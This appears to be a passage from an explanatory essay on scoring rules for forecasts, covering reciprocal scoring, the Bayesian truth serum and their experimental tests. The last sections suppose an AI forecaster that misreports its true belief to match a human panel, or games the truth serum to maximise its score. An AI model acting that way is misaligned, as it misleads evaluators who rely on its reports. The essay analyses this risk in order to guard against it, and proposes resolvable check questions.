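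In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 members of the public, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price and new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score its answers. The table shows the median errors in standard deviations from the third group's average, so lower is better:

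| Group | Error of the central estimate | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Paid for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Unscored | −0.34 | −0.32 |

On the first measure, paying people to match the panel worked about as well as paying them for accuracy, and on the second it worked slightly less well (p = 0.03). So the method makes people try harder. But all the outcomes arrived within four weeks, and on questions like these the forecasts of a superforecaster panel are usually a good stand-in for the truth. That is much less certain for the questions the method is meant for.

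The second study came closer to those. In August 2020, 22 forecasters with excellent records, in two teams, estimated how many American lives each of 13 policies would save from COVID-19. Karger and colleagues asked them to imagine the government imposing each policy immediately. An ordinary conditional question would have been misleading, because governments are more likely to require masks when an outbreak is bad. A forecaster could therefore expect more deaths if a mask rule is adopted, while still believing that the rule saves lives.

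The teams worked separately, and their rankings of the policies for 2020 correlated at 0.83. Later research supported some of the rankings, such as the low place for banning gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the teams' choice of a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy.

The forecasters also estimated total deaths, which could be checked. Their median estimate for 2020 was 280,000, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. To the extent that both teams made the same mistake, it did not reduce their prize money.

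Forecasters also have a reason to leave out what only they know. A forecaster who has read an important article in a language that few others understand will move her forecast away from the other team's if she uses it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams to make it less likely that everyone misses such an article. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all 50 miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. In a survey after the study, 7 of 19 forecasters said their reported forecasts had sometimes differed from their true beliefs, though usually not by much.

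### Rewarding answers that are surprisingly common

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed another method in 2004, the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and also predicts how many people will give each answer. As Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, explain, an answer then earns

$$\text{score}=\ln\frac{\text{share of people who gave the answer}}{\text{geometric mean of the predicted shares}}.$$

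Suppose 100 researchers say whether a line of work will still matter in ten years. Thirty say yes and expect 35% of the group to say yes. The other 70 say no and expect 15% to say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 19.3% | +0.44 |
| No | 70% | 78.4% | −0.11 |

The minority answer wins because more people agreed with it than the group predicted. People have to guess beforehand which answer will be more common than predicted. Most treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think, so those who believe "yes" expect more agreement than the group as a whole does. "Yes" therefore looks to them like the better answer to give, and those who believe "no" have the same reason to say "no".

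Weaver and Prelec tested this with 133 people who marked which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented, so claiming to know them suggested dishonesty or carelessness. People who knew that the best scores would earn $25 claimed fewer of the invented items than a comparison group and about as many of the real ones, even when they were also paid 10 cents for every item they claimed. This is encouraging because Weaver and Prelec think the assumptions behind the method's mathematical proof are unlikely to hold in any real data. But people already know whether they recognize a name, so the experiment shows only that the method can make them honestly report what they know. It doesn't show that the method can identify which honest beliefs about the future are right.

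Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* describes a related method that does try to find the right answer. The organizer treats the surprisingly common answer as more likely to be true, which in the example would mean accepting "yes" although 70% said no. This makes sense if the 30 researchers who said yes know something the others don't. If they are just enthusiastic about their own field, the numbers could be the same and the method would pick the wrong answer.

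### Errors that all the forecasters share

Reciprocal scoring and the truth serum both score forecasters against each other, so neither can penalize a mistake that everyone makes. This is a serious problem when the forecasters are copies of one AI model. Suppose all the copies give a 90% chance to an event whose true chance is 20%. Their expected Brier penalty is 0.65, but their penalty under reciprocal scoring is zero because each team matches the other. Under the truth serum, if every copy answers "yes" and predicts that all the others will, each scores ln(100%/100%) = 0, as it would if "yes" were correct.

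*Collective Revelation* explains that truth-serum-style results assume that people's beliefs come from independent random events. Copies of a model learned from the same data, so their beliefs don't meet this assumption. Adding more copies doesn't help, because 50 copies that search in the same way will probably all miss the same article. Different models make a better panel, but they can also share mistakes if their developers trained them on much the same text.

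The opposite difficulty arises when a forecaster judges a question better than the people who evaluate it. An AI system that gives a safety method a 70% chance of working, and knows that a human panel will say 30%, earns most from reciprocal scoring by reporting 30%. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. If the system puts three times as much weight on the prize as on the truth, it will report (70 + 3 × 30)/4 = 40%. The panel will see a forecast close to its own and have no reason to suspect it has missed something.

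The truth serum fails here for a different reason. It gives people an incentive to be honest only if they use their own opinion as evidence of what others will say. A system that can predict the 100 researchers' answers without relying on its own opinion can calculate that "yes" will score 0.44, so it has an incentive to answer "yes" whatever its own judgment is.

A laboratory using either method can include some questions that it can later resolve, and check whether forecasters who agree are also right. The COVID-19 study in effect did this, since the death totals exposed an error that the close agreement about policies would never have revealed. The check works best if the resolvable questions depend on the same beliefs as the others and forecasters can't tell which ones are resolvable, though a capable AI system may well be able to.
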